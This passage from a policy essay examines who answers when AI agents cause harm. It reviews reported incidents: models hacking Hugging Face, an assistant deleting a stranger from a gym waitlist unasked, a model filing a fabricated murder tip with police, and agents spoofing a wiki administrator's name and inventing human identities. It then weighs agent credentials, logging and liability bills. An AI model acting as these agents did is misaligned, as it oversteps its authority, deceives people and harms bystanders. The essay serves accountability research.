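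OpenAI accepted that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which is different from accepting liability. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent", and says it wasn't clear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Even if it didn't, a hacking charge would be difficult without intent.

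The breach has so far prompted an FTC investigation and bills in Congress, but it has done less to establish what such an intrusion costs the company that causes it. The September lawsuit against OpenAI seeks no money. If the economic argument for liability is right, a clear price would matter more than the investigation or the bills to the next developer planning a similar test.

### A place in a fitness class

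In August the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit (Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026). Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class. When he asked whether he could move to the top, the assistant removed the person in first place.

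The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, reproduces the message in which the assistant described the missing check to Andrew, said it had tested this on the person first on the waitlist, and told him he had moved up to third. The assistant seems to have acted when Andrew had only asked a question.

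The victim is the person who lost the place, like the man whose bank account froze because of somebody else's agent. That person had no dealings with Andrew and no obvious way of finding out what had happened, since a missing booking looks like a glitch or a staff mistake. The operator was easy to find because the assistant had told Andrew what it did, and his story reached journalists.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, responded the day after the report. It said that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it (ASD, 2026). The agency treated the case as a warning about agents that take unintended shortcuts.

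A place on a waiting list is worth very little, so nobody is likely to sue over it. But the law on deployers might help least in a case like this, because Andrew was using the assistant for himself, and the EU's AI Act puts no deployer duties on private users. The company behind the booking software was much better placed to prevent the harm, since it could fix the check for every member at once.

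### A false tip about a murder

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or making destructive submissions, but not from filling in forms. The model left the name field blank and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

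The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. A believable tip could have sent officers after an innocent person or raised a family's hopes.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the tip. Anthropic made it public 11 days later, on 9 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

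The tip was one of several incidents in the same report. Claude models had also filed visa forms, exploited software flaws on other organisations' servers and got around restrictions on paid data. The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), a Reuters story, says some of the websites involved belonged to governments. Anthropic accepted that its models had done these things, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is probably the most concrete change a developer made in any of the five cases.

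The White House responded quickly to Anthropic's disclosure with a directive to AI firms. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says the directive warns firms to secure their systems. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) and Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) say it requires them to report such incidents. President Trump had announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days before the disclosure, the Washington Examiner reported.

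A reporting requirement addresses the smaller part of the delay. Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last 11 of the 83 days between the tip and the disclosure. If it had reported on the day it found the tip, the police would still have waited ten weeks. To shorten or prevent that wait, a company would have to search its logs promptly or not let a model submit forms on live websites.

### How the cases compare

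Applied to the five incidents, the four conditions give this result:

| Incident | Could anyone find the responsible party? | Could anyone prove its part? | Could it change or stop the system? | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | Not by name; the operator came forward after 6 days | Partly; the agent's posts were public, its instructions were not | Yes, but it kept running for 6 days | Unknown |
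| PocketOS | Yes, at once | Yes, though four companies could share the fault | Yes | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Yes, after 11 days | Yes, from both companies' records | Yes, once OpenAI knew | Yes |
| Fitness class | Yes, because the agent told its user | Yes, from the agent's message | Yes, but it couldn't undo the removal | Probably, as the loss was small |
| False police tip | Yes, after 72 days | Yes, from Anthropic's logs | Yes, once Anthropic knew | Yes |

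The first column shows the most trouble. Finding the operator took longer than it should have in three of the five cases, and one of those operators is still unnamed. Money was hardly a problem, partly because the losses were modest and two of the operators were among the richest AI companies.

The third column makes the situation look better than it was. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their models, but only after they learned what the models were doing. An operator who isn't watching can stop a model but won't know there is a reason to. The case of MJ Rathbun's operator is worse, because the operator heard about the negative reaction and only told the agent to be more professional.

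### Open weights, agent chains or an unread log?

Open weights were not clearly necessary for any of these failures. The models at PocketOS, at Hugging Face and on the police website were closed, and their developers could have cut them off. Shambaugh says that OpenClaw agents as a class run on a mix of commercial and open models. An open model would have made MJ Rathbun's operator even harder to trace, but the operator stayed hidden while using several companies' models. Each company may well have had an account in the operator's name, but Shambaugh had no way of knowing which companies to ask.

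Agent chains, in the sense of one company's agent hiring another's, also did little harm. The closest case is PocketOS, which used a model, a coding tool and a cloud platform from three suppliers, but these were ordinary suppliers that PocketOS had chosen and could name. The Hugging Face case is a better warning, because nobody could attribute one link, an unidentified test system, even though two capable companies were investigating closely. None of these cases involved an AI copy that had escaped its owner and was supporting itself financially.

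The delays had more ordinary causes. An anonymous account hid MJ Rathbun's operator. In the other two slow cases, the log existed, but the company that held it hadn't read it or hadn't connected it to the victim's complaint. This is encouraging for the usual approach to deployer accountability, since a company can read its logs sooner without new technology. It also means that the cases hardly test the erosion argument, which concerns models without a supplier, long chains of agents and systems without an owner.

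### Incidents that nobody recognises

No outside victim identified the operator unaided in any of the five cases. PocketOS was both victim and operator. In the other four, the identification came from the operator's side, through an anonymous message, an internal investigation, a chat that a user happened to read and a search of old logs. Such a list would not include people who cause harm with a downloaded model and keep quiet about it.

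Known incidents are therefore a biased sample, and the false police tip could easily have been missing from it. The tip form accepts anonymous messages, and this one read as if an ordinary person had written it. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 60 days, the police would have seen the tip as spam.

Finding such cases takes a lot of searching, even for a company that wants to find them. Anthropic found those three intrusions in July by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That review missed the police tip, which was almost two weeks old by then. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Few deployers could search that much, and a hobbyist may keep no transcripts.

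Companies may also know about an incident and say nothing. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the story came out in September. The agents made some of their edits under an administrator's username with one Latin letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. A victim of either deception would probably have looked for a human culprit.

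People can also mistake a human's actions for an AI's. Shambaugh's 5% allows for a human who pretended to be an AI, and he cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Much of what is known comes from AI companies testing unreleased models with some safeguards removed, which is weak evidence of how often an ordinary booking assistant goes wrong.

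Known incidents could make accountability look much more successful than it is. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a year, half of them run by companies that keep logs and half by unknown people with downloaded models. The companies find and disclose 30 of their 50. Victims recognise only one of the other 50 as the work of an AI, and never learn who ran it. The public can then name the operator in 30 of the 31 incidents it knows about, or 97%, but in only 30% of all 100.

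## Can agent identities and activity records lead back to a person?

In that example, 20 of the companies' 50 incidents stay hidden even though the responsible company has a log. Victims would depend less on companies reading their logs if every agent had to show who it worked for when it used somebody else's service. If all the companies' agents did so, victims could trace up to 50 of the 100 incidents instead of 30. The Philadelphia police could have learned Anthropic's name the night the false tip arrived. Much of the technology already exists, but it won't help trace the other 50 incidents unless people who want to stay hidden also have to use it.

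### How a credential leads back to the travel firm

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Like an aircraft's tail number, the ID would identify one particular agent and link to information about it, such as past incidents. The ID could also link to the agent that started this one and to any agents this one started.

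An ID shows which agent acted, but not whether anybody authorised the action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add a signed permission from the person or organisation the agent acts for. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. If the travel firm and its two suppliers had used such a scheme when the customer asked to move her hotel stay, it could have worked like this:

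1. The travel firm proves who it is to an identity provider, an organisation whose word other companies trust.
2. The firm registers its assistant with the provider, so that others can look the assistant up.
3. The firm signs a credential that names both itself and the assistant, and sets out what the assistant may do and for how long.
4. The payment company checks the signature before its agent takes the job, and gives the screening agent a narrower credential.
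5. Each company records what its agent received, what it did and what it passed on.
6. If something goes wrong, the firm revokes the credential, and services that check it stop accepting it.

The credentials might contain these limits:

| Agent | What its credential allows | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Travel firm's assistant | Move this hotel stay by one night and request up to $60 | 1 hour |
| Payment agent | Charge this card once, up to $60 | 10 minutes |
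| Screening agent | Check this card for signs of fraud, but not charge it | 2 minutes |

These limits would have saved the trip. They let the assistant move the hotel stay but not cancel anything, so the reservation system would have rejected the cancellation whatever the other two agents reported.

For this to work, the reservation system has to enforce the limit, because telling the model about it isn't enough. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard, since a model may misread them or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them. They suggest having a model translate the firm's wishes into precise rules, a person check those rules, and ordinary software apply them.

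The credentials also have to prevent each agent from passing on more authority than it received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes cryptographic methods for doing this. In one common design, each credential contains the one before it, and a service checks every signature and applies the strictest limit. The screening agent can't give itself permission to charge the card, because the payment company's signature covers the limits.

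An agent can still do harm within its permissions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent splitting a harmful task among several sub-agents, so that each part may look harmless. The survey describes one system that tracks what an agent has already done and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. This works only if someone has anticipated the combination, and few people would have thought to forbid a fraud check followed by a cancellation for non-payment.

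### Revoking a credential

Revocation is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the screening agent also works for a hotel chain. If the payment company revokes the agent's permission, its work for the hotel chain should continue. The survey describes a method that treats permissions as a network and removes only the revoked link, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as someone else independently authorises it.

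Short expiry times reduce the need for revocation. A thief with a credential that allows 20 cancellations an hour could cancel 480 trips (worth $960,000 in total) if it lasts a day, but only about three (worth $6,000 in total) if it lasts ten minutes.

Many companies still give agents permanent keys instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agent at PocketOS found its access token in an unrelated file. NIST recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and methods that require proof of a second, secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Even then, an agent that can read every file on a machine might find the secret key too.

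### Whose name should the record contain?

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every hand-off between agents, showing which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The OpenTelemetry project has already published common formats for recording agents' actions, so Srinivasan sees the lack of a legal duty to keep such records as the main gap.

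An agent's records probably shouldn't list its developer first. If the screening agent wrongly reports a man as a fraudster, the company that trained its model may have had nothing to do with the mistake. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes linking each action to the agent's user and deployer as well as its developer, which would be more useful to a victim than the developer's name alone.

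With those links, the man whose bank froze his account could work back from the bank to the screening firm, then to the payment company and the travel firm. If one company had failed to keep its records, the trail would end there, but he could name that company. That is much better than a chain in which every company says it only passed on somebody else's data.

The signatures would show that the travel firm authorised its assistant within certain limits, but not whether the firm had been careless. He would still have to prove carelessness some other way. Chan and colleagues also warn that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence against anyone, because an attacker might use an innocent person's ID, and that person may not have the expertise to show what happened.

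### What do current standards and bills require?

No law described here yet makes companies use such a scheme for agents in general.

| Measure | Status | Who it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity project | Planned, after a draft paper in February 2026 | Businesses that choose to follow it | Separate identities for agents, links to human users, reliable logs |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Launched in January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents, voluntarily | Limits on agents' access, and human approval at important points |
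| AI AGENT Act | US Senate bill, introduced in July 2026 | Large online platforms and providers of consumer agents | Registration, auditable records, permission that users can revoke |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | US House bill, introduced in September 2026 | NIST, federal agencies and their contractors | Standards for listing agents, verifying who runs them and cutting off their access |

NIST isn't a regulator, and its AI Agent Standards Initiative is still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how to tie an agent's actions to a human's approval and how to keep logs that nobody can alter without being detected. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports that more than 600 formal responses arrived, but by November the demonstration project was still only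 planned.

Booth and colleagues would begin the project with agents inside businesses and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, although a victim is most likely to need help with the external ones. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem inside the US government, where the official Doug Cossa says agencies don't yet share a way to establish an agent's identity.

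Singapore's framework came out earlier and is broader. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework aimed specifically at agents. It is guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't break any new rule.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. It would make certain large platforms accept outside agents that act for consumers, such as a personal assistant that looks for the cheapest hotel. In exchange, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC, keep records in real time and act in the user's interest. According to *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from Warner's office, agents would also have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

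The registry would lead a victim to the provider, which should know who its user is. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't cover an agent that takes over a user's browser and acts as if it were the user. The bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. If the customer's own registered assistant booked a $900 hotel room when she wanted a $150 one, the records would show what happened but wouldn't settle who should pay.

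The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is closer to a tracing law. It would direct NIST to write standards within a year for finding every agent on an organisation's systems and checking who built and runs each one. The checks would require evidence beyond "just a vendor's word", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* explains that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

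Large buyers can spread a standard without a general mandate. If the US government bought only agents with verifiable identities, most big suppliers would build them in and might then sell the same products to everyone. But both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress.

### Tracing an agent that has no credential

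The unknown person who downloaded a model and used it to cancel the customer's trip had no reason to attach a credential to the agent. That person may still have needed a machine to run the agent on and a way to pay for the machine.

Suppose the travel firm's log contains a network address belonging to a cloud company. The cloud company's records show which account was renting that machine at the time and which card paid for it. The bank that issued the card has checked the cardholder's identity, as financial firms must. None of these records depends on the agent cooperating or the operator being honest with the victim. South and colleagues mention proposals to extend these "know your customer" checks to companies that supply computing, so that the cloud company would also have verified the name on the account.

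An operator may evade these checks by using a stolen card, false documents or a company set up for the purpose. Someone who runs a small model at home needs no cloud account. If the agent is running on a hacked computer, the records identify another victim. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that a network address may not reliably identify one agent, and several customers may share an address. The checks also work only if the cloud company keeps its records until a victim complains.

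Even when all the records exist, the customer can't simply ask a bank for a stranger's name. She would need the police or a court, and that may cost far more than $2,000. Credentials could save the most effort here, because the travel firm could see immediately from an agent's credential which company to contact.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with scam phone calls. A user's agent starts several sub-agents with different AI companies, which each make calls through a telephone service. If the telephone company stores every sub-agent's ID with its call records, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Without IDs, the police could try to trace network addresses through internet providers. Chan and colleagues concede that in this case IDs might save the police time without letting them do anything they couldn't do before.

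### When should a service refuse an agent?

Issuing a credential to an agent doesn't ensure that it will be used. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls all the software around it and can remove whatever attaches an ID. Knowing where the model came from wouldn't identify the operator either. The pressure to use an ID has to come from the services the agent is trying to use.

Chan and colleagues would focus on services that directly affect the world, such as large payments and telephone calls. If banks, telephone companies and travel sites refused agents without credentials, the unknown person would have to identify themselves, give up or find a way round the rule. An honest hobbyist would need an easy way to get a credential. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that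 the applicant controls the website's address. An equivalent for agents would show that the same agent had come back, but it wouldn't show who was running it unless somebody also checked that person's identity.

Refusing agents that lack a valid credential could also limit an agent that copies itself. While the copies are in the travel firm's account, the firm can give each one its own short-lived credential linked to the original agent. If a copy escapes, the firm doesn't renew its credential. When the credential expires, the copy loses access to every service that requires one, even if nobody knows where it is running. This would work best if the signing key were locked in hardware that the copy couldn't take with it. If all the copies could carry the same key, 135 of them might present themselves as one authorised agent.

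An escaped copy could still use services that don't check credentials, or persuade somebody to lend it one. Chan and colleagues think that users may hesitate to lend an ID, because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. The copy could also ask somebody with a credential to buy things and pass them on. Chan and colleagues compare this with buying alcohol for minors, and expect it to be hard to prevent. Either kind of helper would at least be a person investigators could find, and might have to answer for what the agent did.

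### Agents that look like people

An agent can avoid these rules most easily by passing as human, often without anyone intending to deceive. If the customer gives her assistant her password for the travel website and it cancels the trip by mistake, the firm's log shows that she cancelled it herself. A submission to NIST published by the OpenID Foundation (2026) compares this practice to giving another person your password, and warns that investigators can't tell whether the human or the agent was responsible.

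Businesses can fix this for their own staff by giving agents separate accounts. NIST considers consumers a harder case, because a website has little control over the agents its customers use and may struggle to tell them from people. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

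Refusing agents without credentials could make this worse by giving operators a reason to disguise their agents. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services could demand an ID from any visitor that failed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from software. They considered this a temporary measure because software was getting better at passing such tests.

Lawmakers could punish those who disguise their bots. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) announced in July, would require automated web crawlers to identify themselves, ban those connected with generative AI services from posing as humans, and let the FTC seek civil penalties. This might deter a company with a reputation and money to lose, but the FTC would first have to find out who was behind a disguised crawler.

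Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because the trail looks complete but leads to the wrong party. OpenAI's models obtained several credentials during the break-in at Hugging Face, and a perfect record of their owners would have pointed to the people who had lost them. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Better protection would make such false trails rarer, but highly capable models are also getting better at finding exposed credentials.

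### Who pays for traceability?

Most people who would carry these credentials will never harm anyone, but they would still give up some privacy. South and colleagues note that an identity provider in their scheme could see which services a person's agents use and build a detailed picture of that person's life. If an agent books a clinic appointment, contacts a divorce lawyer and looks for a smaller flat, the provider can learn a good deal about its user without reading any messages.

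Technical measures can reduce this risk. An agent can show each service a different identifier, so that two services can't easily match their records. It can also use credentials that reveal one fact at a time, such as that its principal has passed an identity check, without giving a name. Chan and colleagues would allow only the authorities to see a user's identity in some cases. That protects people from businesses, but not from a government that forces the company holding the records to hand them over.

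Whoever issues or accepts credentials also gains power. A travel website could cite safety as a reason to refuse outside assistants when its real motive is to stop customers from comparing prices. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three arrangements. If platforms decide which agents to admit, they can shut out useful ones after others have invested in building them. If users decide, agent companies have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Zhang and Xu prefer a system in which a platform must accept agents that meet a published standard and may refuse the rest. This wastes less value than either alternative in their simulations, which are illustrative and don't use data from real disputes. The system also depends heavily on whoever runs the certification.

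Certification would be hardest on small developers. If it cost $50,000, a company with a million users would pay 5 cents per user, while one with 500 users would pay $100 per user. Partly for reasons like this, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps more slowly.

That recommendation conflicts with the case for refusal, since a scheme that accepts everybody identifies only those who volunteer. A reasonable compromise is to vary the rule with the action. An agent without a credential could read the travel firm's prices but not cancel a booking or charge a card. This would protect the customer without making everybody identify themselves to browse the web.

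### Ball's line between speech and computing

Dean Ball draws a similar line in Hyperdimensional. He argues that people should still be able to run anonymous social media accounts, because a society without anonymous speech doesn't have real freedom of expression. A website could check that an account belongs to a human without learning which human. But he thinks nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing or order synthetic DNA anonymously. He also thinks an agent that contacts a business or buys something should, in many cases, have to show whose agent it is.

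Ball would also bar agents without an owner from operating some physical equipment. For example, any capable agent might be able to operate a bulldozer over the internet, but only one tied to a responsible human would be allowed to.

The attack on Scott Shambaugh shows how hard it is to separate speech from action. MJ Rathbun's operator could have passed an anonymous check that they were human, opened a blog and then handed it to the agent. To prevent that, the blogging site would have to detect the handover or keep the operator's name in a sealed record that a court could open. A sealed record would have helped Shambaugh but would also worry a dissident who uses an agent to translate and publish criticism of a government.

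The computing rule is easier to defend because renting many expensive chips is a commercial transaction that relatively few people need to make. The rule wouldn't cover a small model on a home computer, but it could make running a large model or thousands of copies in secret much harder. Those are the cases where one unidentified operator could do the most damage.

Ball doubts that the United States could build such a system. Ball thinks a government-led effort would probably fail because Americans distrust federal identification schemes and the government lacks the competence. A private company or charity might do better, but people would have to trust it with a record of the person behind every agent.

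## Should developers, hosting companies or insurers bear the cost instead?

If nobody can trace the person whose agent cancelled a customer's trip, the law could still make someone else compensate the customer. That could be the developer that trained the model, the host that offered it for download or rented out the machine it ran on, or an insurer. All of them are easier to find than an anonymous operator, but they had less control over what the agent did.

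### Why charge the developer?

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on agents still has essential gaps, especially concerning model developers. The most capable models come from a few well-known developers, most of which can pay large damages. These developers also make the design decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, stresses in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that developers alone control a model's training data, testing and safety mechanisms. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers paying a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

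Some flaws are also worth fixing only if the developer fixes them once for everyone. Suppose a model tends to confuse booking changes with cancellations, which costs each of 200 travel firms $50,000 a year, and the developer could fix this for $1 million. The fix would save the firms $10 million a year in total, but no single firm would pay $1 million to save $50,000 a year. A developer that had to pay for the harm would fix the flaw.

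Contracts can remove that incentive. An indemnity clause is a promise to reimburse somebody else's losses, and according to the institute, developers routinely use these clauses to push liability onto smaller companies. If the travel firm has signed one and a customer wins her case against the developer, the travel firm would end up paying, and the developer would save nothing by fixing the flaw. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) expected developers to have the bargaining power to get such terms because other companies would badly want their models. Arnold recommended limiting these clauses while still letting developers promise to cover their users' losses.

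### What would deployers do if developers paid?

The same reasoning counts against making developers pay for all the harm. The travel firm would then save nothing by paying for the check on large batches of cancellations, so it wouldn't pay for it. A landlord who leaves an agent in charge of the boilers on a freezing night would have just as little reason to check them.

A developer that hosts its own model can use its contract to require a confirmation step, charge careless clients more, or close their accounts, much as an insurer would. But it often doesn't know what a client has connected the model to, and it can't do any of this to someone who has downloaded the weights.

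One Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would instead protect developers from liability when a professional uses an AI tool to serve a client and the tool makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the tool's known limitations and keep that information up to date, and it would lose protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. This protection makes some sense when a doctor can check the tool's answer, but less when an agent acts before anybody has seen its answer.

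Liability for released weights is the hardest case. Suppose a developer expects releasing a model to earn it $20 million in extra business, and there is a 3% chance that somebody will use a copy to cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $30 million, so a liable developer that could pay in full would keep the weights private, even if the release were worth $500 million to hospitals, researchers and small firms that pay it nothing. A developer with only $100 million in assets would expect to lose $3 million, so it would release the model. So would a developer that no American court can reach, because it would expect to lose nothing.

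Such a rule might therefore stop releases by the developers most able to compensate victims, and leave the market to those less able to. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models because they say these strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the models are more likely to do the opposite. Large enough liability would have the same effect as a ban on companies that can pay damages, because they would stop releasing the models.

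A narrower rule can also leave a loophole. Arnold considered making developers strictly liable when someone steals a model's weights and misuses them. If the rule didn't also cover open release, a developer could avoid liability by publishing the weights, because public weights can't be stolen. Arnold suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers, or letting developers apply for protection from it.

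### Four liability proposals

Most current American proposals would put more of the cost on developers, but they differ widely in which harms they cover. The table has five rows because the Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for state legislatures.

| Proposal | Who pays | On what standard | For which harms | Open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers who modify or misuse a system, or whose developer can't answer for the harm | Negligence, broken warranties, and strict liability for dangerous defects | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological | No exemption; deployers may have to stand in for the developer | In the Senate since September 2025 |
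| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents | Knowledge for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | No special rule reported | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Strict liability | Harm that developers' agents do to third parties | No special rule reported | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute, product liability | Developers, distributors and deployers | Defect, under state product law | Those that state product law covers | The developer stays liable for changes it should have expected | Model bill |
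| Future of Life Institute, catastrophic harm | Developers of the most capable models | Strict liability | Catastrophes only | Liable for five years after release | Model bill |

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would do the most for ordinary victims. Unlike the EU's Product Liability Directive, it covers purely financial loss, so the customer could claim her $2,000. It also covers harm to reputation, which was Scott Shambaugh's complaint. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what was wrong with the model. Developers couldn't use contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability.

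The bill is less strict with deployers. A deployer generally isn't liable if it uses a system as the developer intended and doesn't substantially modify it. The judge must dismiss that deployer from the case if the developer is in court and able to pay. The landlord could probably use this rule, although his tenant might still sue him for negligence under state law. The travel firm might not be able to use it, because the firm built its own assistant and the bill counts anybody who designs or codes an AI application as a developer.

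The most useful provision for open weights, though it doesn't mention them, allows the deployer to be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. A travel firm that downloaded a free model from an unknown foreign laboratory would take on that laboratory's liability as well as its own, so it would have a good reason to prefer a developer that can be sued and can pay damages. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also require foreign developers to name someone in the United States who can receive legal papers, and the attorney general to keep a public list of these agents. That requirement helps with developers who want American customers, but not with models that have already been widely downloaded.

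The AI Agent Accountability Act targets the gap in hacking law, which requires intent. As 葉 describes it, an operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, prosecutors would have little trouble proving that OpenAI knew its models could hack, because it was testing their hacking skills at the time, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. The bill would leave part of the gap open, because neither the operator nor the developer would be liable if a well-tested agent with sensible safeguards still used a stolen password.

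Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it took reasonable care. That would close the gap for the owner of the stolen password, at least where a developer's own agent used it.

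The Future of Life Institute's two bills divide the problem by size. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or altered version, but only for five years. This limit gives developers and their insurers an end date, although the copies will still work after it.

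The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could escape liability by proving that somebody else's substantial alteration caused the harm. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. Since people routinely strip the safeguards from open models, a developer would struggle to use this defense when someone did so.

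The institute's summary of this bill is misleading about who would be liable. According to the summary, liability would fall only on the leading developers and not on start-ups, but the bill also makes distributors and deployers liable if their conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm. A start-up that adapts a model for resale would count as a distributor. I think the bill's actual rule is better policy because it leaves deployers with a reason to be careful.

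### Can the administration rely on lawsuits?

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue that existing liability law works better. At the White House in September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

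One argument for this position is that a lawsuit can address a danger that no regulator foresaw. Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that state injury law and the FTC's powers could already support claims over AI, and he praised the common law's ability to adapt. But he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Courts adapt slowly, and only when somebody sues. Developers may release several successors to an AI model in the time a court takes to decide one case. Haykel notes that makers of self-driving systems avoided liability in most cases for years, until in August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to produce consistent rules.

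The preference for lawsuits also isn't a reason to oppose most of the bills in the table, because they mainly change who can sue and what they have to prove. Durbin and Hawley point out that their bill doesn't tell companies which steps to take. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) still predicted that Hawley's bills would set American AI and the economy back. A draft Senate bill could conflict more directly with the preference for lawsuits, because it would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Most injury claims rest on state law, so if the override covered those claims, it would remove the lawsuits the administration says it relies on.

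In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for liability legislation after the withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive.
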